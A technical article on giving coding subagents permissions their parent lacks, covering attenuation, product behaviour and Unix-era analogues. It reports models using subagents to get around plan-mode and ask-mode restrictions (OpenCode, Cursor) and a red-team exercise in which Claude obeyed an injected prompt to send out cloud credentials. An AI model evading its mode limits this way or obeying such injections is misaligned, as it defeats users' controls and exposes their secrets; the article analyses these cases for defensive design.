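# Granting a subagent more capability than its parent

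## Agents, subagents and the limits placed on them

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model work on software by reading and editing files, running commands and reporting back to a user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and both companies publish detailed rules for what their agents may do. A coding agent can hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent or child. The child usually gets the same permissions as the parent agent that started it, or fewer. It then can't do its part of the job if that requires something the parent may not do, such as reaching a website or running a program. Giving the child the extra permission is called elevation. The main difficulty is limiting the permission to that child and that job.

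### The model and the host program

The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent combines two pieces of software, a language model and a host program. The model only takes in and produces text. The host program, which developers often call a "harness", is an ordinary program around the model that does what the model cannot, such as opening a file or contacting a server.

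A tool is a function that the host program makes available to the model. Willison's *How coding agents work* uses a weather function as its example. The host program gives the model a description of the function and instructions for calling it. The model outputs a line naming the function and a city. The host program extracts that line, runs the function, and returns the result to the model as text. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful one runs commands in a shell, the text interface to the operating system.

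*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same steps in Codex. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The host program sends the request to the model along with the list of tools. The model responds with a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The host program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request.

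Some tools come from outside the host program. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for such connections. The user configures the server, and its tools join the list the model receives.

Nothing the model writes affects the machine until a program acts on it, and that program can reject it. Codex sends the model a description of its limits, including which folders it may write in and when it should ask for permission. This description helps the model avoid requests that would fail, but it doesn't enforce the limits.

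### Starting a subagent

In most coding agents, starting a subagent is a tool call like any other. In *Subagents*, Willison describes asking Claude Code to change how his blog displays edits to a page. Before changing anything, Claude Code started a search subagent with written instructions to find the templates, Python, JavaScript and styling behind the current display, and to look in three named directories. The subagent searched for a few seconds and returned a summary that pointed to, among other things, lines 139 to 202 of one file, and the parent continued from there.

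The child starts with a fresh context, meaning the text that the model has in view. In Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the company explains that the child sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files its parent has read. It gets its own standing instructions, a task message that the parent's model writes, and usually the project's instruction files. Only its final report goes back, although the parent can send follow-up messages. (A "fork", which copies the whole conversation into the child, is the exception.)

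Subagents are used mainly to save space in the parent's context. Willison puts the most a model can take in at around a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and notes that results are often better below 200,000. A long test log uses up a lot of that. Anthropic therefore suggests delegating tasks such as running tests, fetching documentation and processing log files. Running tests requires permission to start a program, and fetching documentation usually requires network access, so a parent with tightly restricted permissions may be unable to do the jobs that are most worth delegating.

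### Tool lists, approvals and sandboxes

A permission is a rule that allows an agent to take one kind of action. Three separate mechanisms can implement such a rule, and people often confuse them.

The tool list determines which tools the model gets. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for example, has no tools for writing or editing files. The list is a crude control once it includes a shell. Anthropic's example "safe-researcher" agent has three tools for reading and searching, plus Bash, the shell tool. Anthropic describes it as unable to write files, and it has no file-writing tools, but the shell command `echo hello > notes.txt` also writes a file, so something other than the tool list has to protect the files from this agent.

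Approval rules determine when the agent must stop and ask. Before a tool call runs, the host program checks it against the rules, then runs it, refuses it, or shows an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until someone answers. For shell commands, the program checks the text of the command. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* point out that, because of this, a rule against commands that start with `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, does not stop a script that deletes the same folders.

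The sandbox limits what a running process can access. The operating system enforces these limits on the process and everything it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists version control, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the network and can only reach a proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox that checks each host's name against a list. Anthropic says the boundary holds whatever command the model chooses, even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

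| Control | What it settles | Who enforces it, and when | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool list | Which tools the model gets | Host program, when it offers the tools | A shell tool can do most of what the missing tools did |
| Approval rules | When the agent must stop and ask | Host program, before a tool call | They judge the request, and the process may do more |
| Sandbox | What a process can touch | Operating system, while the process runs | It often covers shell commands only |

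Each limit can change while the others stay the same. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists two setups with the same read-only sandbox. With approvals set to "on-request", Codex asks before it edits a file, runs a command or uses the network. With approvals set to "never", it can only read files, because nobody is there to approve anything else.

The gap in the last row of the table matters a good deal for network access. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when a user turns it on, it covers only shell commands. File tools, web tools and MCP servers run outside it, so a list of allowed hosts for shell commands doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool. Codex has the same gap for MCP servers, and Bolin writes that they must enforce their own guardrails. An agent is therefore offline only if the sandbox blocks the network, the tool list contains no live web tool, and no MCP server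 is fetching pages for the agent.

### Why the network and new programs come last

Reading is normally the first permission an agent gets. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code, at launch, allowed reads but required approval for writes, shell commands and network access. Codex's read-only mode has similar limits. Users soon relax the rule on writing, at least inside the project folder. Network access stays restricted for longer. Codex's default mode lets the agent edit the project and run routine commands but keeps network access off, and Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed hosts.

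A network connection can let prompt injections in and secrets out. A prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions, and it can appear anywhere in the material the agent reads. Anthropic mentions a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes every malware check and still loads a poisoned README into the model's context. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys, so the safety of those secrets depends heavily on commands having no way to send them anywhere.

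In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt that looked like routine setup work into Claude Code. One step told the agent to read the file with the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have helped, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

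Starting programs is risky for a different reason, because one permission grants many others. Without a sandbox, a program runs with the user's own rights, so it can read, write, delete, open connections and start further programs. A command's name reveals little of this. `make test`, for example, runs whatever code the project has defined under "test", and anyone who approves the command approves that code too. Rules that match a command's text can miss what the command starts. Anthropic notes that a pattern written for `docker` does not match a script that starts Docker internally.

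Limits on network access and file access also depend on each other. Anthropic argues that an agent with open network access could send out the keys that log a user in to other machines, and that an agent with free access to files could escape its sandbox and gain network access. One way to escape is to edit the agent's own settings, so Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings files even in folders where the agent may otherwise write.

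### An example: will the upgrade break the build?

Suppose a developer is working with a parent agent that may only read one code repository, so it cannot write, run commands or use the network. In Codex this would be read-only mode with approvals off. The developer asks whether upgrading a library from version 4 to version 5 would break the build.

The parent can get some of the way by finding every place where the project uses the library. It lacks two facts. One is what changed in version 5, which the library's maintainers list in release notes on their website. The other is whether the project's tests pass with the new version. The obvious plan is to start two children: one to read the release notes on that one host, and one to run the test suite. (Assume that version 5 is already installed in a test copy of the project. Otherwise the second child would need the network as well, as it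 often would in practice.)

The developer, or whoever set the limits, could refuse. The parent then reports what it found in the code and says it cannot answer the rest, and the developer reads the notes and runs the tests by hand. Refusing adds no new risk, but it is the least useful outcome, and a developer who has to do this every day will probably end up switching the limits off.

Or the developer could widen the parent's limits for the whole session, allowing both the host and the test command. Current tools make this easy. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code asks about a new host and the user answers "Yes", the host stays open for the rest of the session. The parent, and any child that inherits from it, could then read the repository, contact an outside host and run code, a combination neither job needs. A malicious line in the release notes would reach an agent that can start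 programs, and code hidden in the test suite could send the repository out.

The remaining choice is to grant each child one narrow permission and leave the parent's permissions unchanged. The first child, which reads the release notes, can contact one host but cannot run commands, so a prompt injection in the notes could not make it run one. The second child can run one command but has no network access.

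Existing products already support this in part. In OpenAI's *Subagents*, one sample child has a read-only sandbox and its own MCP server for looking up documentation. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can name an MCP server that connects when the child starts and disconnects when it finishes, and the parent never gets the server's tools. Deep Agents, LangChain's toolkit for building agents, goes further with file access. LangChain's *permissions* states that any file rules a developer sets for a child replace the parent's, so a child could read a folder that is closed to its parent.

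Elevation means running a child agent with at least one permission that its parent lacks. The usual rule, attenuation, limits the child to permissions its parent has. An elevated child need not be more powerful overall. For example, a parent that can read a source code repository but has no network access could start a child to read release notes online. The child needs network access but not the repository. Withholding the repository is safer, because a request to an allowed host can carry text out, and a child with both permissions could leak the source code.

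Agents with separate permissions can still influence each other, because the parent writes each child's task and reads each child's report. A malicious instruction in the release notes can reach the parent in one child's report, and the parent may then copy it into the task of the child that runs the tests.

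## The usual rule that a child gets no more than its parent

Let P(a) be the set of permissions that agent a holds. Attenuation is the rule that P(child) ⊆ P(parent) whenever one agent starts another, which means that the parent holds every permission the child holds.

### Why the rule limits a whole tree of agents

A host program can keep every agent in a session within the first agent's permissions by checking only that each child's permissions lie within its parent's. The proof is by induction on the number of steps between an agent and the first agent, r. At zero steps the agent is r itself, and P(r) ⊆ P(r). Now suppose that every agent n steps down holds only permissions in P(r). An agent n + 1 steps down has a parent n steps down, so its permissions lie within its parent's, which lie within P(r). A user can therefore limit every agent by limiting the first, without knowing how many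 children it will start or what their tasks will be.

The rule has to hold at every step, because if one child gets an extra permission, every agent that child starts may hold it too.

The proof also limits each agent separately, which isn't enough for permissions that run out with use. Suppose the first agent may take 100 actions an hour. Ten children with the same limit would each satisfy the rule, but together they could take 1,000 actions an hour. To prevent this, the host program has to keep one count for the whole tree.

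One way to ensure that a child gets no more than its parent is to give it only the permissions that its parent holds and its own definition requests. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) recommends a similar "permission intersection" for agents that act for a person. Impersonation is simpler, but it gives the agent the user's whole identity, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets everything the user's login token allows. With an intersection, the child may start without a permission it needs, and the problem may not appear until halfway through the job. A host program can instead refuse to start the child and report which requested permission the parent lacks.

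### An older example: macaroons

The rule is older than coding agents. Macaroons, an access token format that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, enforce it with cryptography. A service signs a token with a secret key. Anyone who holds the token can add a condition, such as "only files in `docs/`" or "only before 3 p.m.", compute a new signature from the old one and the new condition, and pass on the token with only the new signature.

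The recipient can add further conditions in the same way. They can't remove one, because they would need the earlier signature and can't compute it from the new one. When someone presents the token, the service recomputes the signatures from its secret key and checks that every condition holds. A parent could narrow such a token for a child without contacting the service, and neither of them could widen it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, call this "a natural fit for delegation chains".

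### How current systems apply it

ZeroClaw, an agent runtime with public source code, comes close to the formal rule. Its `spawn_subagent` tool runs the same agent again on a smaller task, and by default the child gets the parent's policy unchanged. If the code that starts the child supplies a different policy, ZeroClaw compares it with the parent's field by field. The fields include the folders the child may read or write, the commands it may run, how long a command may take, and whether riskier commands need approval. The comparison is reversed for forbidden paths, because a child with fewer forbidden paths can do more.

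If any field in the child's policy gives it more privilege than its parent, ZeroClaw doesn't start the child, and the error names the field. One test in the ZeroClaw source adds `/secrets` to the child's writable folders and passes only if the start fails with `/secrets` in the error message. Parent and child also share one hourly count of actions and one daily total of cost. Another test uses up the parent's hourly allowance, starts a child with a valid policy, and checks that ZeroClaw refuses the child's first action.

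The field-by-field check has made little difference in practice because, according to ZeroClaw's documentation, as of June 2026 both places in the code that start a child pass on the parent's policy unchanged, and a child can't start children of its own. The check covers only `spawn_subagent`. A second tool, `delegate`, hands a task to a different agent that the operator has set up, and that agent runs under its own policy. A parent without network access could use `delegate` to reach an agent that has it, if the operator has allowed the parent to use the tool.

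Codex relies more on inheritance than on comparison. As OpenAI described it in May 2026, a child inherits the current sandbox policy. A custom agent's definition file can set a different sandbox mode, but Codex reapplies the user's choices from the session when it starts the child. If the file gives the child write access to the project but the user has switched the session to read-only with `/permissions`, the child will be read-only.

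The same step can also give a child more access than its own file specifies. If the user has chosen `--yolo`, which turns off the sandbox and the approval prompts, a child whose file specifies read-only also runs without them. OpenAI doesn't explain there what happens when the parent's read-only mode comes from a configuration file rather than a choice made during the session. A custom agent's file can override the same settings as an ordinary session's configuration, so it seems a child could end up with write access that its parent lacks.

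Codex also has rules about individual commands, and a change titled *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* made children share their parent's rules. The exception is the "guardian", a child that reviews other agents' requests. These rules can allow commands as well as forbid them, so giving every child its parent's rules isn't always the cautious choice.

Claude Code has several permission modes, which determine what an agent can do before it has to ask. A child's definition can name a mode, and if it doesn't, the child uses the main conversation's. Whether Claude Code honours the definition depends on the main conversation, as Anthropic documented in November 2026:

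| Main conversation's mode | What the mode does | Mode the child runs in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `default` | Asks the user for permission | The one in its definition, except `bypassPermissions` |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses whatever would need a prompt | The one in its definition, except `bypassPermissions` |
| `plan` | Allows read-only exploration | `plan` |
| `acceptEdits` | Accepts edits to project files without asking | `acceptEdits` |
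| `auto` | Has a classifier model review actions | `auto` |
| `bypassPermissions` | Skips permission prompts | `bypassPermissions` |

The exception for `bypassPermissions` dates from version 2.1.267. Before that, a child's definition could turn off permission prompts for the child while the main conversation still had them. Now a child can skip them only if the main conversation does.

This still isn't strict attenuation. When the main conversation is in `default` mode, a child can run in `acceptEdits` and change project files without asking, although its parent would have to ask. That is a small elevation, and the product already supports it. (So do MCP servers that only the child can use.)

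The three broadest modes have the reverse problem, because a child's definition can't choose a stricter mode. A child defined with `plan` runs in `bypassPermissions` if the main conversation does. Anthropic warns developers that children may behave in less constrained ways than the main agent, and that `bypassPermissions` gives them "full, autonomous system access". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode, so the restriction now affects many users. For them, the mode in a child's definition has no effect unless they first change the main conversation's mode. They can still limit what the child can do by shortening its tool list.

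Deep Agents doesn't require a child's permissions to be a subset of its parent's. According to LangChain, a child inherits its parent's file rules only if it has none of its own, so a developer who adds a single rule to narrow the child's access drops all of the parent's rules. If the parent's list denied access to a folder of secrets, the child's list has to repeat the denial.

### The fault in OpenCode's plan mode

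The proof assumes that the host program has a complete record of the parent's restrictions. This assumption failed in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Its plan mode is for working out changes before making them, so an agent in that mode may not edit files. In OpenCode issue 6527, a user reported that the agent could start a child that edited files. A screenshot shows the model reasoning that plan mode barred it from editing but that it could start subagents without that limit. The user then reproduced the fault in a fresh session, where one child created a text file, dated 31 December 2025, and later added to it. The user admitted to some goading in that session but had first found the behaviour by accident.

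The fault came from how OpenCode stored and passed on permission rules. It kept some rules on the agent, meaning a role such as "plan" or "general", and others on the session, meaning one particular conversation. Plan mode's ban on editing was on the agent. When OpenCode started a child, it used the child's own default permissions and added only the rules from the parent's session. According to a comment in OpenCode's test for a later report of the fault, that session had no rules in plan mode. The child therefore inherited no rules, and its defaults allowed editing.

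OpenCode's developers fixed this by adding the parent agent's edit denials to the child's rules. When several rules match, OpenCode uses the last one, so a denial at the end of the list overrides an earlier rule that allows editing.

The developers didn't forward all of the parent agent's denials, though. Another test in the same file has a "controller" agent that may only start an "executor", which may read files and run shell commands. The test fails if the controller's restrictions take those permissions away from the executor. OpenCode therefore lets the child do more than its parent in this case. Denials on the session, however, apply to every agent in it, including the child, whatever its role allows. The distinction is useful, but it leaves a gap in plan mode, because a child that can run shell commands may be able to write files with them even though it can't use the editing tools.

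The same code has also given children too few permissions. In *fix(session): merge per-call tool rules into session permission*, the contributor remorses (2026) traced a case in which OpenCode gave a child the right rules and then immediately overwrote them with a shorter list. The child therefore asked for access to a folder that the user had already approved for the parent. OpenCode merged the fix in June 2026.

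Fixes of this kind can bring back the original fault. Kurki (2026), in *fix(opencode): inherit MCP tool allow permissions in subagent sessions*, found that children could see MCP tools but not use them, and proposed copying the parent session's "allow" rules for those tools. The proposed code also copies any rule that allows everything, and puts the copies after plan mode's edit denial. The last matching rule wins, so if the parent session has a rule that allows everything, the child would be able to edit files again.

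Other products have had similar problems. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, plan mode's denials had a lower priority than the rules for subagents, so those rules could override them. jerop (2026) raised the priority of the denials in February 2026. According to one user's report, *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, a read-only agent in the Cursor editor started a child with a shell and told it to query a local database, and the user stopped the child by hand.

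### What agent frameworks enforce

Developers who build their own agents from a general framework may get no such rule. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for VotalAI, a company that sells access control for agents, examined three popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorization rules for MCP. They assumed an attacker controls everything the model writes, and tested whether the surrounding software would still confine the agent to the permissions it was given.

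They considered four attacks. One is the confused deputy, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate permissions on the attacker's behalf. The others are credential theft, a prompt injection that gets an agent more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised child with overly broad permissions. From these they derived eight requirements, including attenuation and having software outside the model decide on access.

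They tested LangGraph by running a real workflow with a script in place of the model and checking whether tool calls outside the agent's task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP, they read the July 2026 version of the specification.

Dantuluri and Sundi found that the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default, and that out-of-scope tool calls went through. MCP fully met one requirement, short-lived credentials, and partly met several others. Their two tables differ on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit records, but both list attenuation as absent.

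These findings are about the frameworks' defaults. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own limits. The study also doesn't cover finished products such as Codex and Claude Code, which do have inheritance rules, so it can't show how common the problem is among the agents most people use.

The authors then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When a parent delegates a task, the broker creates a new token for the child that is no broader than the parent's, expires soon and works only for that child. It then checks the token at every tool call. The broker stopped all four attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so the broker depends on another system to verify each agent's identity.

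In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised child that held the parent's full credential could take all of them, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used. Most of that difference comes from the set-up, which gave children very small tasks in a large environment, and the authors caution that the size of the reduction depends on the ratio between the two. The timing is more informative. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, while a model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond, so speed is not a good reason to leave the check out. The authors haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the frameworks.

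### What the rule costs

Attenuation blocks legitimate tasks along with malicious ones. In the library upgrade example, the parent may only read the repository, so none of its children could contact the release notes' host or run the tests, however narrow the job. The broker would also refuse both children, because it can only narrow a parent's existing permissions.

The rule also means that a parent must hold every permission any of its children will need. For the upgrade, that is the same combination of repository, network and program access that makes widening the parent's permissions risky. OpenCode's controller avoids this because it can start an executor that reads files and runs commands, even though the controller can't do either itself.

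In most products, however, the easy way to unblock a child is to give its parent more permissions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures cover all kinds of use, so they don't measure how often a blocked child was the reason.

OneDev is a platform for hosting and building code. Its templates for running OpenCode already used a flag that skips permission prompts, but the flag didn't carry over to subagents. The proposal *Enable Open Code skip-permissions env var in built-in templates* would add an environment variable to the templates by default, so that every subagent skips the prompts too.

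## Who can supply a permission that the parent lacks

A parent agent can't grant a permission it doesn't hold. If a host program let it, the parent could get around its own limits, as happened in OpenCode's plan mode. The extra permission has to come from an issuer, meaning the person or program whose authority backs the grant. In the library upgrade example, the developer would be the issuer, and the parent could only request the permission.

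It helps to separate three rights. The right to use a permission lets its holder take the action, such as contacting the host that has the release notes. The right to request it lets an agent ask for a child that can contact that host. The right to grant it lets its holder say yes. In the example, the parent has only the right to request, the child gets the right to use, and the developer has the right to grant. (The developer can also open the release notes in a browser, but that isn't what makes them the issuer. A security administrator might approve hosts all day without being able to contact any of them.)

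### Setuid: a program that runs with its owner's rights

Unix has had a way to start a program with more access than its caller since the early 1970s. Ritchie (1979), in *Protection of Data File Contents*, a patent on what Unix users call setuid, gives the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has consumed. Users should be able to see their own entries and nobody else's. Ordinary file permissions can't express that, because they let a user read either the whole file or none of it. Ritchie's solution works like this:

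1. The file's owner writes a program that reads the file, checks who is running the program, and returns only that person's entries.
2. The owner lets everyone run the program and sets one extra bit on it, the set-user-ID bit.
3. When someone runs the program, the system treats it as the owner's for as long as it runs, so it can open the file.
4. When the program ends, the system restores the caller's own identity.

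With setuid, the right to request is permission to run the program. The owner grants access by setting the setuid bit, and only the program reads the file. `sudo` is a setuid program that checks a list of who may run which commands as the administrator.

Setuid gives a program every right its owner has, which is far more than access to one file. Only the program's code, which the owner wrote in advance, restricts it to its purpose. A subagent has no such code, and its actions depend on text that comes partly from websites and partly from the parent, so the limits have to be in the permissions themselves.

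A setuid program also starts in an environment that its less privileged caller has set up. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* lists some of the special cases this has required. For example, Linux doesn't let ordinary users call `chroot`, which changes what a program sees as the top of the file system, because they could use it to show a setuid program a forged password file. Lennart Poettering, a developer of the Linux service manager systemd, argues in remarks reported by OSnews that setuid programs have to clean up many such settings themselves and have a bad record of doing so. A parent agent also shapes its child's environment, since it writes the task and may have edited files in the folder where the child will work. The host program should therefore set up an elevated child from its own settings and take as little as possible from the parent beyond the task.

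### Hydra: extra rights to one object

Hydra, a research operating system from Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, had a narrower mechanism called amplification. A Hydra program reaches every object through a capability, an unforgeable reference that also lists what its holder may do with the object. Suppose a programmer creates a new type of object, a data file, and doesn't want other programs to tamper with its internal layout. The programmer gives out capabilities that lack the rights to read or write the contents directly. But the type's own procedures, such as one that appends data, need those rights. Amplification gives them those rights, as Cohen and Jefferson explain in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*.

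The append procedure contains a template with three fields: the type of object it applies to, the rights the caller must have, and the rights the procedure will get. When a program calls the procedure, it passes a capability for a file. Hydra checks the file's type and the caller's rights, which here must include a right to append. If either check fails, the call fails. Otherwise Hydra gives the procedure a new capability for the same file, with the template's rights in place of the caller's. The caller's capability doesn't change.

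The caller needs the append right to make a request, and the procedure gets the use right. Only someone who holds the capability for the type itself can make a template for that type, so that person is the issuer.

Amplification adds rights only to objects that the caller passed in. A malicious procedure could damage those, but a template gives it no way to reach the caller's other files. The caller can also rule some rights out. Cohen and Jefferson imagine a user who urgently needs a printed copy of a file but has heard that a bug in the listing procedure might erase the file. The user removes the modify right from the file's capability before passing it to the procedure. Amplification can't restore that right, because the new capability has it only if both the template and the original do. This also prevents the procedure from making harmless changes, such as tidying up the file's layout.

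A parent agent's request could follow the same pattern. A request for "the release notes at this address" is much less risky for an issuer to grant than a request for "the network".

### OpenSSH: asking a small privileged process

OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote machines, needs the powers of root, the Unix administrator account, for a few operations such as checking passwords. Earlier versions kept root's powers throughout a session, so a single bug could hand an attacker the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server in two. An unprivileged worker handles the network traffic, and a privileged process called the monitor waits for its requests. (In Unix terms the monitor is the parent process. For the comparison with agents, though, the worker corresponds to the restricted parent agent and the monitor to the host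 program.)

The monitor has a table of the requests it will accept, and the table changes as the login proceeds. The worker can't ask it to check a password, for instance, until the monitor has confirmed the user name. If the worker makes a request that isn't allowed at that point, the monitor shuts down. It can answer an allowed request in three ways:

- It does the work itself and returns the result. It will sign a message with the server's private key, for example, but it never gives out the key.
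- It opens something the worker couldn't open, such as a terminal, and passes the open file to the worker.
- It starts a new process with a different identity. After login, the server should continue as the user who logged in, but a worker without root's powers can't change its own identity. The worker therefore saves its state and exits, and the monitor starts a replacement that takes on the user's identity and loads the saved state.

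Of the three, only starting a new process resembles elevating a subagent, and Provos and colleagues call it the hardest to implement. In OpenSSH, the monitor could do the work itself for most privileged operations. Similarly, an agent's host program could run the test suite and return the log without an elevated child. It could also fetch the release notes, but then the parent would have the whole page in its context, along with any prompt injection in it. An elevated child makes more sense when the job takes several steps and some judgement, such as finding which of forty releases changed a function.

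Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH into a small trusted monitor and a restricted process, changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000. Two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, then ran without special privileges. The split would have contained all five of the security flaws they discuss, including some that nobody knew about when they built it. Logins took about as long as before, and OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory. This is good evidence that a restricted process can get what it needs through requests to a small trusted one. The monitor's task is simpler than a host program's, though, because it accepts only a short list of fixed requests, whereas an agent might ask for any host or command.

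### Granting without using

In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, granting permissions you lack requires an explicit permission. Administrators group permissions into roles, then use a binding to assign each role to users or programs. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, you can create or change a role only if you already hold every permission in it, at the same scope, or have the `escalate` permission. For example, someone who can't list the cluster's secrets can't create a role that allows it unless they have `escalate`. The same rule applies to assigning a role, but the exception is `bind` instead of `escalate`.

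By default, therefore, users cannot grant permissions they lack, and an administrator can find every exception by searching for two words. Exceptions can also be narrow. One sample configuration lets a user assign three named roles without holding them, but only inside one namespace, a subdivision of the cluster.

The rule can't explain the first grant, since nobody yet has permissions to pass on. Kubernetes starts from a superuser credential. A coding agent's host program starts from the user's account on the machine or from an administrator's policy.

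The built-in `edit` role also provides a way around the rule. Its holders can't view or change roles, but they can run programs under any service account (an identity for software) in their namespace, and those programs have the account's access. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that some privileges let holders escalate their access. An agent that can start a child under a stronger identity, as with ZeroClaw's `delegate` tool, is in much the same position. In practice it has a right to grant, even if its policy doesn't use the word "grant".

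The user in the sample configuration could presumably assign the three roles to themselves, because the rule limits which roles can be assigned, not who can receive them. This raises the question of whether a right to grant a permission without using it means anything. The question came up on a PostgreSQL mailing list in August 2025, when someone wanted a database administrator to manage which doctors belonged to a group with access to clinical data, without the administrator being a member. In PostgreSQL, the INHERIT option applies a group's permissions to a member automatically, the SET option lets a member switch to the group's role, and the ADMIN option lets its holder add members. Laurenz Albe suggested giving the administrator only ADMIN. In his test, the administrator could add a doctor but got "permission denied" when trying to act as the group.

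Luzanov (2025) replied that this protects only against accidents, because the administrator can grant itself the two missing options with one command. He proposed taking ADMIN away and providing a stored procedure that runs with its owner's rights, the database equivalent of setuid. The procedure adds any account the administrator names except the administrator's own.

That is better, but it checks only one name. If the administrator belonged to another group, it could add that group and inherit the access. It could also add an account whose password it knows. A parent agent is always in much the same position as in this last case, because it writes the instructions for the child that receives the permission. If the host program approved every request automatically, the parent would get most of the benefit of the permission without holding it. The issuer therefore has to consider what the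 parent could make the child do, including when the parent is following a prompt injection.

### Why the host program has to start the child

Another reason the parent can't elevate a child by itself on Linux is that two of the kernel's sandboxing mechanisms can only add restrictions.

Any process can set the `no_new_privs` flag on itself. Its child processes inherit the flag, and nothing can unset it. Once the flag is on, starting a program can't grant new privileges, so set-user-ID bits have no effect and `sudo` stops working.

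The other is seccomp, which filters a process's requests to the kernel. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that child processes have the same filters as their parent, and Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* adds that the filters stay in place when a process switches to a different program. A process may be able to add filters, but they are cumulative, as another developer told Kerrisk (2012) on the kernel mailing list, so a new filter can't allow a request that an old one refuses. An ordinary process must also set `no_new_privs` before it installs a filter, because otherwise it could impose the filter on a setuid program, which has more privileges than the process does.

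If the parent used its shell to launch a second copy of the coding agent, the copy would run under the limits of the shell's sandbox. The host program normally starts subagents from outside that sandbox, so it can run the child's commands in a new sandbox with different limits.

A newer alternative to `sudo` takes the same approach. According to Debian's *run0*, the command sends a request to the service manager, the program that starts and supervises the system's background services. After a separate authentication step, the service manager runs the requested program with more privileges as a new service, which inherits no credentials from the caller. This works even on systems where `no_new_privs` has disabled setuid.

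A sandboxed process can still gain access if something outside the sandbox provides it. According to the kernel documentation, `no_new_privs` doesn't stop a process from receiving an open file that another process passes to it. A network proxy outside the sandbox, like the one in Claude Code, could allow connections to one more host while the kernel's limits stay the same. In both cases, a program that the parent doesn't control decides whether to grant the access.

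The list of grants needs the same protection, because a parent that could edit it could grant its subagent permissions that the parent itself lacks. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), two Microsoft engineers who work on an agent for cloud operations warn that any control within an agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

### A formula for the child's permissions

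The host program can work out what a child gets from four sets:

E = ((P ∩ R) ∪ G) ∩ C, on condition that G ⊆ A

To determine a child's permissions, the host program starts with those that the parent has and the child's role definition asks for. It then adds the grant, which can include anything the issuer has authority to grant. Finally, it removes anything above the ceiling, which is the most that the user or administrator allows any agent in the session. If the program added the grant last, the grant could exceed the ceiling.

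For the library upgrade, the two children would come out as follows:

| Set | Child that reads the release notes | Child that runs the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Read the repository | Read the repository |
| R | Contact the library's host | Read the repository, run the test command |
| P ∩ R | Nothing | Read the repository |
| G | Contact the library's host | Run the test command |
| C | Read the repository, contact the library's host, run the test command | The same |
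| E | Contact the library's host | Read the repository, run the test command |

Suppose the parent also asks for network access to a package registry for the tests, and the developer approves without looking closely. The registry is then in G but not in C, so the child doesn't get access.

If G is empty, E = P ∩ R ∩ C, which lies within P. This is the usual rule, so a system that supports grants behaves like an ordinary one until somebody issues a grant. If the parent issues the grant itself, it can draw only on its own permissions, so A = P. Then G ⊆ P and again E ⊆ P, so the child gets no permission the parent lacks, however the grant is worded.

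Any permission the child has that its parent lacks must come from the grant, G, because P ∩ R contains only permissions the parent has. Reading the grant is therefore enough to learn how a child exceeds its parent.

The ceiling applies to each child separately and contains both the library's host and the test command, so the formula allows an issuer to grant both to one child. Splitting the job was meant to avoid that combination. To prevent it, either the issuer has to refuse to grant both, or the host program needs another rule about which permissions can't go together.

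The host program can keep a grant from reaching grandchildren by letting a child pass on only P ∩ R ∩ C, which excludes the grant, instead of all of E. A grandchild that needs to contact the host then needs its own grant.

### Why grant rules should stay simple

Under attenuation, the first agent's permissions limit every other agent's. Rules that add permissions make the limit harder to find. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine in general whether a permission might spread.

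Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells, and if they are, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A command leaks a right if it puts that right in a cell that didn't have it, and a starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands leaks it.

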